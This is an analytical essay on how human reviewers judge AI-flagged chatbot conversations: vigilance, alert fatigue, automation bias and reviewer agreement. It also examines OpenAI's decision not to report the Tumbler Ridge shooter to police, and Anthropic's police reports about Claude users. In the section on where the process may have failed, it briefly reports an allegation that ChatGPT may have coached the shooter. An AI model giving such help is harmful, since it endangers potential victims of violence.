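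Experiments on working content moderators are rare, and the available one tested whether they believed headlines, not how well they judged flagged cases. Researchers asked employees of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, how interesting headlines were and later asked whether headlines were true. The Indian and Filipino employees were more likely to rate false headlines as true if they had already seen them, according to the Inquirer's *Online content moderators can fall for misinformation*. Chat reviewers mostly judge danger rather than truth, but repetition might matter when a user makes the same false accusation against a neighbour in every conversation and the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it.

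### Fatigue and repeated alerts

Wartime radar work prompted Mackworth to study sustained attention in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and had to report the occasional double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, after which performance worsened only slightly. Psychologists call this drop in performance vigilance decline.

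The jumps lasted only a moment, whereas a chat stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between the older vigilance experiments and medical screening. Mackworth's percentages don't apply directly to chat review, because a tired reviewer can reread a message, but a reviewer can also skim. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

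*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a job more like chat review, in which people checked AI-generated video adverts for errors, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. One reviewer checked 60 adverts without seeing the AI judges' findings, and marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. Two weeks earlier, the same person had checked the same adverts with the AI's findings on screen, and the rates were 61%, 50% and 59%.

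This was an exploratory analysis of one person, and nobody knows how many scenes were actually wrong, so some of the drop could reflect better judgement or practice. Still, the pattern should concern providers whose reviewers read conversations for a full shift. A reviewer who starts to skim after message 40 of a long chat could easily miss a sign of danger in message 180.

Alert fatigue is a different problem, in which people become less likely to respond to warnings when they get too many, especially if the warnings repeat. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders from their medical records software (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point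 increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The clinicians did not become less responsive to a new kind of alert over time, and the researchers found no effect of workload itself.

The study was observational, so the reminders may have been less useful for the patients who triggered many of them. But the finding about repeats fits chat review well. A novelist who writes about murder every evening can trigger the same classifier for months. After dismissing the first ten flags, a reviewer may barely read the eleventh, even if the novelist has stopped writing fiction and started describing a real neighbour. Hiding the earlier dismissals would make the reviewer read more carefully, but would also remove the context needed to recognise the novelist. It might be better to show the reviewer what has changed since the last review.

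### Agreement between reviewers

Two careful, rested reviewers can still disagree about the same conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used AI models to play users with conditions such as psychosis or depression, and another model to score the chatbots' answers. They recruited 27 doctors from the UK and the US to check these scores.

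The doctors saw single exchanges (one user message and the chatbot's reply) and rated from 1 to 10 how unsafe each reply was for the user's mental health. They did not know which chatbot had written the reply, how the AI judge had scored it, or what condition the simulated user had. They gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, and 104 of the exchanges had ratings from at least two doctors. Two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41, and a doctor's ratings correlated with the AI judge's at 0.49.

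A correlation of 0.41 is much better than chance but low for a decision that one person makes alone. Suppose two reviewers each escalate the 10% of cases they rate worst. If their ratings follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.41, the second reviewer would escalate only about 27% of the cases the first one escalates, compared with 10% by chance. The outcome for a user would then often depend on which reviewer opened the conversation.

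Averaging several ratings would help. If *r* is the correlation between two reviewers and *k* reviewers rate each case independently, the reliability of their average is:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If individual reviewers' ratings correlate at *r* = 0.41, the average of two reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.58, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.68. Exceeding 0.8 requires six reviewers, which means six strangers read a private conversation.

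Reviewers of real flagged conversations could agree less than the doctors in the study did. The researchers chose exchanges from across the AI judge's whole range of scores, and people agree more easily when some cases are obviously fine and others obviously terrible. A review queue contains mostly cases that software has already flagged as suspicious. The researchers also removed differences in how harshly each doctor rated overall before calculating the correlations. A provider can't ignore those differences, because a harsh reviewer sends more alerts.

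There are also reasons why trained safety reviewers might agree with each other more than the doctors did. The doctors judged the chatbot's behaviour, whereas a safety reviewer judges whether the user is in danger, and a clear statement of intent leaves less room for disagreement. The doctors also saw only one exchange at a time. When a psychiatrist who co-wrote the study scored whole conversations, his agreement with the AI judge was 0.73, measured on a different scale. But he had helped design the test, so his ratings and the AI judge's may reflect assumptions that an outside reviewer wouldn't share. None of the ten doctors who reported a specialty was a psychiatrist.

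Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the AI judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. This is plausible, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.49 is weak evidence that the AI judge is better. With 104 exchanges, a correlation of 0.41 has a confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.56. Microsoft also funded the doctors' part of the study, and the researcher who ran it works there. Even perfect agreement would not show that the doctors or the model were right, because the users were simulated and nobody could follow up to see what happened to them.

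High agreement between reviewers can also be misleading when violations are rare. If only one flag in a hundred is real, two reviewers who dismiss everything will always agree, but they will miss every real case. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (2022) describes a test on a large video platform that avoided this problem. For ordinary traffic, where violations were rare, the researchers compared each reviewer's decisions with an expert's and calculated precision and sensitivity instead of measuring how often reviewers disagreed. A provider could do the same with a sample of dismissed chats if its experts are more accurate than its ordinary reviewers.

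### The influence of the flag

Chat reviewers are rarely neutral at the start, because they know the conversation has been flagged. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough. In the medical studies that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt could combine for their review, *Automation bias* (2012), wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

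Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%.

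Outside such experiments, it is harder to tell whether people who agree with a machine are trusting it too much or learning from it. Agarwaal and colleagues had this problem with 60 of their adverts. In 58% of scenes, the majority of reviewers who saw the AI judges' findings marked the product as wrong. Two reviewers who did not see the findings marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. The reviewer who saw the adverts both ways marked it as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

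Some of the evidence suggests that reviewers trusted the AI too much. They accepted 75% of its findings about products, but only 46% of its flags were correct on a different set of scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output. However, reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 flags about mispronounced words. The main study also probably contained more real errors, since the AI flagged 70% of its scenes, compared with 47% of those in the separately labelled set.

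In the labelled set, the AI caught 26 of 29 faulty scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 good ones. In the main study, it flagged 70% of scenes. If its error rates were the same there, a rough calculation suggests that about 65% of all the scenes were faulty and about 84% of its flags were correct. The reviewers who worked without it would then have missed more than half of the errors. But if the AI wrongly flagged more good scenes in these adverts, the same results would mean that it led reviewers to make mistakes. The researchers say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

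Safety reviewers may be influenced more than the advert reviewers were, because deciding whether an angry message is a threat takes more interpretation than checking whether a catalogue photo shows an extra pocket. A label such as "violence: high" can change how they read every later sentence. Microsoft's reviewers, for example, start from the automatic classification.

Automation bias leads reviewers to confirm more flags and the low-prevalence effect leads them to confirm fewer, so it is hard to predict how a real reviewer would judge them. In the suicide example, the software's label might lead the reviewer to confirm 90% of the real cases instead of 80%, but also 30% of the harmless ones instead of 10%. The reviewer would then pass on 135 more real cases and about 2,000 more harmless ones, and precision would drop from 52% to 29%. If the reviewer instead learned that most flags were false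 and became stricter, precision would rise, but more people at risk would get no alert.

### Planted cases

One remedy is to add cases with known answers to the queue. Airports already do this by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students who searched for letters. In the last of four experiments, with 81 participants, planting extra targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%.

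In an experiment with two kinds of target, planting one kind made participants better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking showed that participants looked first at items resembling the targets they had often seen planted, which may explain the result. A provider that plants only suicide cases therefore shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at recognising a planned shooting. If the same is true of text, even planting shooting plots might not help reviewers recognise a poisoning plot.

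Two other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only one worked, adding bursts of common targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. In the breast-screening experiment *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

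Planted cases would be useful for measuring reviewers' performance even if they never improved it. Evans and colleagues suggest using them for routine audits in radiology. If a provider planted 100 realistic cases and its reviewers caught 80, it could estimate their sensitivity to within about eight percentage points. It could estimate the false-positive rate in the same way by planting harmless chats that look alarming.

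AI models could write the planted chats, so no extra person would have to read a real user's messages. The 27 doctors in the chatbot study called 1% of the simulated exchanges clearly artificial and rated 80% as plausible or genuine. A whole conversation with a matching account history would be harder to fake. The provider would also have to stop a planted case before anyone called the police. In the mammography study, radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report.

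### Second readers

Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. Whether a second reader helps may depend partly on why people miss things. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe evidence that misses in a simple letter search are largely random, so missing a target once is a poor predictor of whether someone will miss it again. A second reader is good at catching random misses, but if a user disguises a plan as a short story, both readers may be fooled in the same way.

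The results also depend on the rule for combining two readers' opinions. The table shows the effect for the 1,350 real and 9,985 harmless flags in the suicide example, assuming that both readers have the error rates used before and make unrelated mistakes.

| Who must confirm the case | Real cases passed on | Harmless cases passed on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1,080 | 999 | 52% |
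| Either of two readers | 1,296 | 1,897 | 41% |
| Both of two readers | 864 | 100 | 90% |

It makes sense to let either reader approve a message to a trusted contact, but a provider might require both to approve a call to the police. The provider could limit the loss of privacy by using a second reader only when the first is unsure, although this would miss cases that the first reader confidently dismissed. Rechecking a random sample of dismissals would cover some of those.

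### Rotation and feedback

Mackworth found that when people watched a dial for brief signals, their performance did not decline if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Regular breaks are therefore a reasonable precaution for chat reviewers, who may also need them to limit psychological injury. But the best interval for reading conversations is unknown.

Moving reviewers between queues is less certain to help. Someone who has just spent an hour on a queue where most flags are real might be more willing to judge flags real in the attack queue. Caruso and colleagues describe one experiment in which a burst of common targets with feedback had a lasting effect of this kind. But Becker's participants improved only on the targets they had practised, so an hour reading spam reports probably wouldn't make anyone better at recognising a stalker.

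Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every answer whether they were right was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect. Praising reviewers on a dashboard for each correct dismissal could therefore lead them to dismiss too many cases. Some researchers have countered the effect with false feedback that exaggerates misses, but a provider that lied to its reviewers about missed suicides would distress them and lose their trust. Prompt feedback on planted cases would be more honest.

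Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed. Neither forcing people to wait before answering nor filming them removed the effect, though filming improved their overall detection. Asking people which item most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but it returned when they then had to decide whether that item was the target. Reviewers might therefore be better at ranking a batch of chats by concern than at judging each one separately. Ranking would help with triage, but someone would still have to decide whether the top case justified an alert.

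### Hiding the machine's score

A provider can hide the score, the category and any highlighted passages, although reviewers hired to read flagged chats will still know that each one was flagged. Hiding these details may lead reviewers to miss more problems. In the advert study, reviewers marked far fewer errors without the AI's findings, even when they spent longer. The slower reviews without findings marked 35% of scenes, compared with 65% by the majority who had seen the findings on the same adverts. In a conversation of several hundred messages, a reviewer with no highlights may never find the message that matters.

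One compromise is to highlight the passages but hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. The provider could then count how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the score and use planted cases to check whether the changes are improvements. Agarwaal and colleagues suggest a related test, in which more reviewers would see the same material with and without the machine's findings.

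The same principle applies to appeals, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already restored an account may go along with that decision. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) recommends re-judging a sample of successful appeals against the original standard without telling reviewers the outcome. If Anthropic did this for some of the 42,000 bans it overturned in the first half of 2026, it could estimate how many of those bans were wrong.

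## The Tumbler Ridge account and OpenAI's decision not to call the police

Reviewers who close a case seldom learn what the user did next, but the outcome of one case is public. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff read a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence, debated whether to tell the Canadian police, and banned the account without telling them. On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself.

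OpenAI has not published the chats, so the public can't judge how clearly they pointed to an attack. The known facts come from OpenAI's statements, unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and the plaintiffs suing the company.

### From the flag to the apology

OpenAI described its handling of the account most fully in a letter on February 26, 2026, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her for breaking the rules but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

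The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) made the staff debate public. According to people familiar with the matter, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some took her writing as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered going to the police, but the number of employees and the split between them come from the unnamed sources.

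The plaintiffs say that two of OpenAI's reviewers considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat of serious physical harm and advised the company to alert the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). No court has yet tested this claim.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban for violent activity, but O'Leary wrote that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then passed the account to the police.

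Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the shooting. The public learned of the earlier ban about ten days after the attack, from the Journal's story and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

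In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter to the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

### The test OpenAI applied

OpenAI has never published its referral criteria in full, and its short descriptions of them differ. The August 2025 wording in the table comes from an announcement that Techdirt quoted at length. A spokeswoman gave the Journal the second version, O'Leary's letter contains the next two, and the last is from OpenAI's April 2026 description of its process.

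| Standard | When OpenAI described it | Decisions it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | August 2025 | Referrals at that time |
| Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | February 2026 | The June 2025 decision |
| "credible and imminent planning" | February 26, 2026 | The June 2025 decision |
| "imminent and credible risk", even if the user does not discuss the target, means and timing | February 26, 2026 | Referrals under the revised criteria |
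| "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | April 2026 | Referrals under the revised criteria |

In ordinary language, a risk is credible if the person seems to intend harm and could carry it out, and imminent if the harm may happen soon. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had known in June that she would attack the following February could have concluded that the risk was not imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for an emergency call, where officers have to decide whether to leave the station now, but it is poorly suited to someone who thinks about an attack for most of a year.

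Someone who writes about shootings for days and has access to guns may be a serious risk without having planned anything. If reviewers had to find evidence of planning, they could agree that the user was dangerous and still close the case.

The revised criteria allow for users who don't discuss the target, means and timing, which implies that reviewers in June 2025 looked for those details, or at least counted their absence heavily against a referral. That is a demanding test for chats with a bot, because a person can ask ChatGPT about guns and have no reason to mention a school or a date.

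If the plaintiffs are right about the two reviewers, those employees had found a credible threat of serious physical harm, which meets every part of the spokeswoman's version of the test except imminence. They may then have disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how soon she might act, or about whether she meant it at all. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which.

### The revised criteria

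O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had revised the criteria "several months ago" with the help of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered it today. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that its reporters repeatedly asked when the change took effect and got no answer.

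O'Leary was writing 16 days after the shooting. If the change came several months before that, then for some time before the attack OpenAI had a rule under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar, but it had already closed her file. O'Leary did not mention any review of old bans under the new rule. This would have been an obvious step, since the people most likely to meet a looser standard are those who narrowly missed the stricter one.

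In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reassess whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that the new criteria would have led to a referral. OpenAI made the claim after learning what Van Rootselaar had done, and everyone who rereads her chats now knows it too. The revised test also still includes the word "imminent", and OpenAI has not explained how a gap of eight months would satisfy it.

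A fairer check would have reviewers who had not seen the case apply the new criteria to a few hundred anonymized accounts banned for violent content in mid-2025, including hers. The criteria would be a real improvement if the reviewers referred her account and only a handful of others. If they also referred half the sample, her account would have been caught mainly because the criteria catch so many accounts.

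### Where the process may have failed

OpenAI's software found the first account, so the decision in June did not result from a failure of detection. The second account is harder to assess because OpenAI has not disclosed whether its classifiers flagged anything in it. O'Leary promised periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence, which may mean that the company had doubts about them. In September, the magazine Mother Jones published what it described as Van Rootselaar's conversations with the chatbot. The conversations raised the possibility that ChatGPT had coached her, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) pointed out that the magazine did not disclose its sources.

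If the Journal's sources are accurate, some of the employees who read the first account judged it correctly. This is limited evidence of skill, because a reviewer who wanted to report every user who wrote about guns would also have been right about Van Rootselaar, and nobody has revealed how many other users the same employees wanted to report. Their disagreement is unsurprising, since the doctors in the chatbot study agreed with one another only modestly.

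OpenAI's August 2025 description of its process made a referral to the police depend on what "human reviewers" found. In the Journal's account, however, employees urged a referral and leaders made the decision. It makes sense to have a senior person approve a call to the police, because that person sees more cases and can apply one standard to all of them. But senior staff may have read less of the conversation, and they also have to consider how reporting an innocent customer would affect the company. OpenAI has not named the people who made the decision or described what they read.

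Distance from Canada may have made the decision harder. The plaintiffs say that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was in California. At the ministers' request, O'Leary promised in the letter to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police forces. With such a contact, a reviewer unsure about a case could at least find out what kind of information the police would want.

OpenAI accepts that its system failed to keep Van Rootselaar out after the ban. Reviewers who came across a worrying message on the second account would have seen an apparently new user, without the several days of gun scenarios that had alarmed their colleagues. A ban therefore does little about a dangerous person unless the provider can recognise them when they return, and it may leave the provider knowing less than before. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*,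 writes that Van Rootselaar used "various accounts" after the ban, but OpenAI has acknowledged only one besides the first.

A referral might not have prevented the attack either. The Journal reported that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. They already had reasons for concern that OpenAI's reviewers probably couldn't see. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, believes the shooting "could have been prevented". A report from OpenAI might have led officers to visit again or to look harder at who had access to the guns, or they might have just added it to their existing records. The outcome would have depended on how the police handled the report, which is no easier to reconstruct than OpenAI's own decision.

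### The case for a lower threshold, and the objections

The simplest argument for reporting more users is that a needless referral may lead to a frightening police visit, which is far less harmful than the eight deaths that may follow a missed one. Eby added that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", and wanted a national minimum that every company would have to meet.

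The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, replied that this means judging the company by what it learned afterwards. He accepts that, with hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban. But he thinks OpenAI should be held accountable for whether it had a sound process and followed it. He notes that the company identified a risk and discussed it.

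The defence that the danger was clear only in hindsight is weaker here than in most such cases, because employees apparently raised the alarm at the time. How much weaker depends on how often a dozen people at OpenAI debate a single user, a figure the company could publish. If this happens only a few times a year, Van Rootselaar's account was one of the most alarming the company had seen, and OpenAI could have reported all such accounts with little harm to innocent people. If it happens every week, the warnings would have looked much like dozens of others that came to nothing.

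False referrals are a more serious objection. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families. Planned attacks are so rare that, in the earlier worked example, more than nine in ten of the cases a reviewer forwarded were harmless. A lower threshold raises that share because the additional cases are less convincing.

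Suppose a provider refers 200 users in a quarter, and 40 of them are really planning violence. That is four needless referrals for each real one. The provider then lowers its threshold and refers another 800 users, of whom 16 are planning violence, which adds 49 needless referrals for each real one. Critics who look only at the new total would see 56 real cases instead of 40 and miss the 784 needless referrals that came with the last 16. The debate should be about whether stopping 16 attacks justifies those referrals, and somebody might still decide that it does.

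The best reply is that the police often know things the provider doesn't. Suppose OpenAI reads a conversation and thinks there is a 1% chance that the user is planning an attack. Police records show that officers once removed guns from the user's home, and such a record is 30 times as common among referred users who are planning an attack as among those who are not. The chance then rises to about 23%. The real increase would be smaller, because the chat and the police record are not independent evidence: a person in crisis tends to generate both alarming chats and police visits. Even so, a chat that is too weak for OpenAI to act on alone may be enough for police in British Columbia to act on when combined with their own records.

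That argument supports telling the police about more cases, but not sending officers to more homes. It is strongest if someone first checks the user's name against existing records and takes no further action if they find nothing. Giansante mentions reported talks between Solomon and Altman about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone notifies the police. Such a panel could also consider threats that aren't imminent, since it would have time to look into them. But more strangers would read private chats, and a user who had done nothing wrong might end up in a government file.

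Geist's main concern is privacy. He argues that low reporting standards would expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that a duty to report could not sensibly be limited to chatbots. Technology companies also handle people's emails, text messages and stored documents, so the same reasoning would apply to almost everything anyone writes. Techdirt, criticising OpenAI's August 2025 announcement, argued that when companies fear being sued over what users do, they respond with more surveillance and reporting.

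Giansante, writing on the website of the Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC, responds by comparing AI companies to banks, which have to flag transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and to health professionals, who have to report some patients who pose a serious threat. She sees no reason why AI companies should choose their own reporting thresholds when other industries that manage public risks aren't allowed to. She also thinks companies that face no penalty for wrong decisions will tend to do nothing.

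The comparison with health professionals is only partly convincing. A doctor has met the patient, can ask more questions, and usually has some idea of whether the patient is joking, while a safety reviewer has only a transcript and can't interview its author. This is a reason to expect more mistakes from reviewers, and so to set a higher threshold for calling the police, or at least to start with a gentler response than a police visit.

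Geist's argument is stronger against new scanning than against a referral in this case. OpenAI's software had already scanned Van Rootselaar's chats and its employees had already read them, so the further loss of privacy would have been the disclosure to the police. A company could report more of the cases it has already read without reading any more. But a legal duty to report that carried heavy fines for missed attackers, and none for needless reports, would give companies a strong incentive to scan more widely and report almost anything.

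Geist would start by requiring companies to disclose their escalation standards and publish yearly totals of what they pass to governments and police. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could write uniform ones. This sensible proposal would have given Solomon his answers before the shooting rather than after, but it would not by itself have led anyone to call the RCMP in June 2025.

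### Canada's response

Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on February 24, and he and three other ministers left the meeting "disappointed". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would regulate if the company did not make changes. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. Besides the new police contacts and better detection of returning users, OpenAI promised to direct people in distress to local help and to be more open about its reports to the police. Eby called the commitments "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge".

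Global News noted that Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. On the day of the Ottawa meeting, two McGill University researchers urged ministers to bring chatbots under a revised online harms law (Owen and Hayes, 2026, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*). The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and Prince George later proposed banning children under 16 from using AI tools. Their proposal would not have covered Van Rootselaar, who was at least 17 when OpenAI banned her.

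The federal government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10 (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). The bill would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission (Department of Justice Canada, 2026, *Bill C-34*). It would require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly" and to have protocols for intervening in crises that involve self-harm, suicide or violence.

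A crisis protocol for violence is not clearly a duty to report, because it could require a call to the police or it could require a chatbot to display a telephone number. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) outlines the bill without mentioning any obligation to notify police. In the same article, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that the legislation could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

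The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. In October OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

### The lawsuits

By November 2026 OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits in a US federal court in California over the shooting. Seven families of victims sued first. School staff and people who were students there at the time filed 30 more suits in September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province announced its own suit on September 21 (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026), and the local school district is also suing.

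OpenAI first argued that the cases were in the wrong country. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company's September motions stressed that the witnesses and records were in British Columbia and that the shooting raised questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The families replied that the people who had reviewed the account were in California, and that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could leave some of them with very little compensation. Each side focuses on the event that suits its case, OpenAI on the shooting and the families on the decision in June 2025.

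On November 18 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits for a different reason, arguing that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police. Altman had apologised seven months earlier for not warning them. His apology is compatible with that argument, since a person can regret failing to do something the law did not require, so it does not settle whether they had a legal duty.

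Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that established a duty for psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers, correctly, that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, but the strength of Stacey's comparison depends on why therapists have the duty. The comparison is much stronger if the reason is that people tell therapists things nobody else hears than if it is that therapists are trained to assess danger. Under the second reason the comparison is weak, though OpenAI does now use mental health experts in difficult cases.

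OpenAI also argues that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. This argument could matter a great deal for claims about what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar. It is less clear how it would excuse employees' decision not to contact the police, so that part of the case probably depends more on whether there was a duty to warn.

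OpenAI's lawyers are trying to prevent the release of thousands of messages between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. Those messages are the best evidence of whether the reviewers who wanted to call the police had recognized a real threat or were just being cautious. They are also a dead teenager's private conversations and may name other people. A court could let experts for both sides read the messages without publishing them. That would at least let someone outside the company check its account of the decision.

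### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI now appears to contact the police with urgent concerns much more often than they contact it. It reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or more than two a day, while governments sent it 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year.

The figure doesn't show whether the new criteria made a difference, because OpenAI gave no number for any earlier period. Rijo (2026) makes the same criticism in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. If OpenAI had made 20 referrals in the spring of 2025, the change would be dramatic, but if it had made 180, the more flexible wording would have changed little. OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference, but two successes out of more than 200 referrals don't show how the rest turned out.

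The announcement that contained the figure also included measures that don't rely on the police. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. These steps could limit what a future attacker gets from ChatGPT, but they could also push the user to another chatbot or a second account before any reviewer has read enough to be worried.

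OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" but hasn't said which data. Counts of referrals by country and outcome would be useful, as would the number of banned users who came back. But even a detailed count of referrals would have left out Van Rootselaar, because OpenAI never referred her. To cover cases like hers, the report would need to include how often a reviewer recommended calling the police and the company decided not to.

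## Anthropic's reports of Claude users to the police

Anthropic has drawn criticism for reporting users to the police, while OpenAI's critics blame it for reading a dangerous user's chats without alerting the police. Some details of three reports Anthropic made in the second half of 2026 are public. In each case, a user typed a violent threat to Claude, Anthropic told the authorities, and no attack followed.

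### The rifle message in San Francisco

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that this was "our safeguards process working as intended". The man told the Standard he had been joking. He had not been arrested or charged when the site published its story on September 4, and no later charge seems to have become public.

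Roughly 90 hours passed between the message and the call. Anthropic hasn't disclosed when its staff first read the message, which named a weapon and a victim. If they read it on Friday and waited, they presumably did not expect an attack that weekend. If nobody read it until Tuesday, the sender could have driven to the office to carry out the threat on Monday morning, before any staff had seen it. Anthropic may have warned its own security guards sooner, which would have protected Amodei better than a late call to the police, but it has not said so.

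The police also had to rely on the company's account of what the man had written. Anthropic declined to show officers the messages, citing an internal policy, the Standard reported, a detail that investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw highlighted in the American Prospect. According to Common Dreams, the company had told them that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", but the message described in the press mentions one person. He may have written more, but the officers had only a summary and could not check it. They might well respond more forcefully to a planned massacre than to an ugly remark about one executive.

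Boguslaw calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", a term from science fiction for punishing people before they have done anything. The label would fit almost any attempt to prevent an attack, since a warning is only useful beforehand. His stronger complaint is about evidence. If a company reports someone for what he wrote but withholds the text, the police cannot find out whether the company has overreacted.

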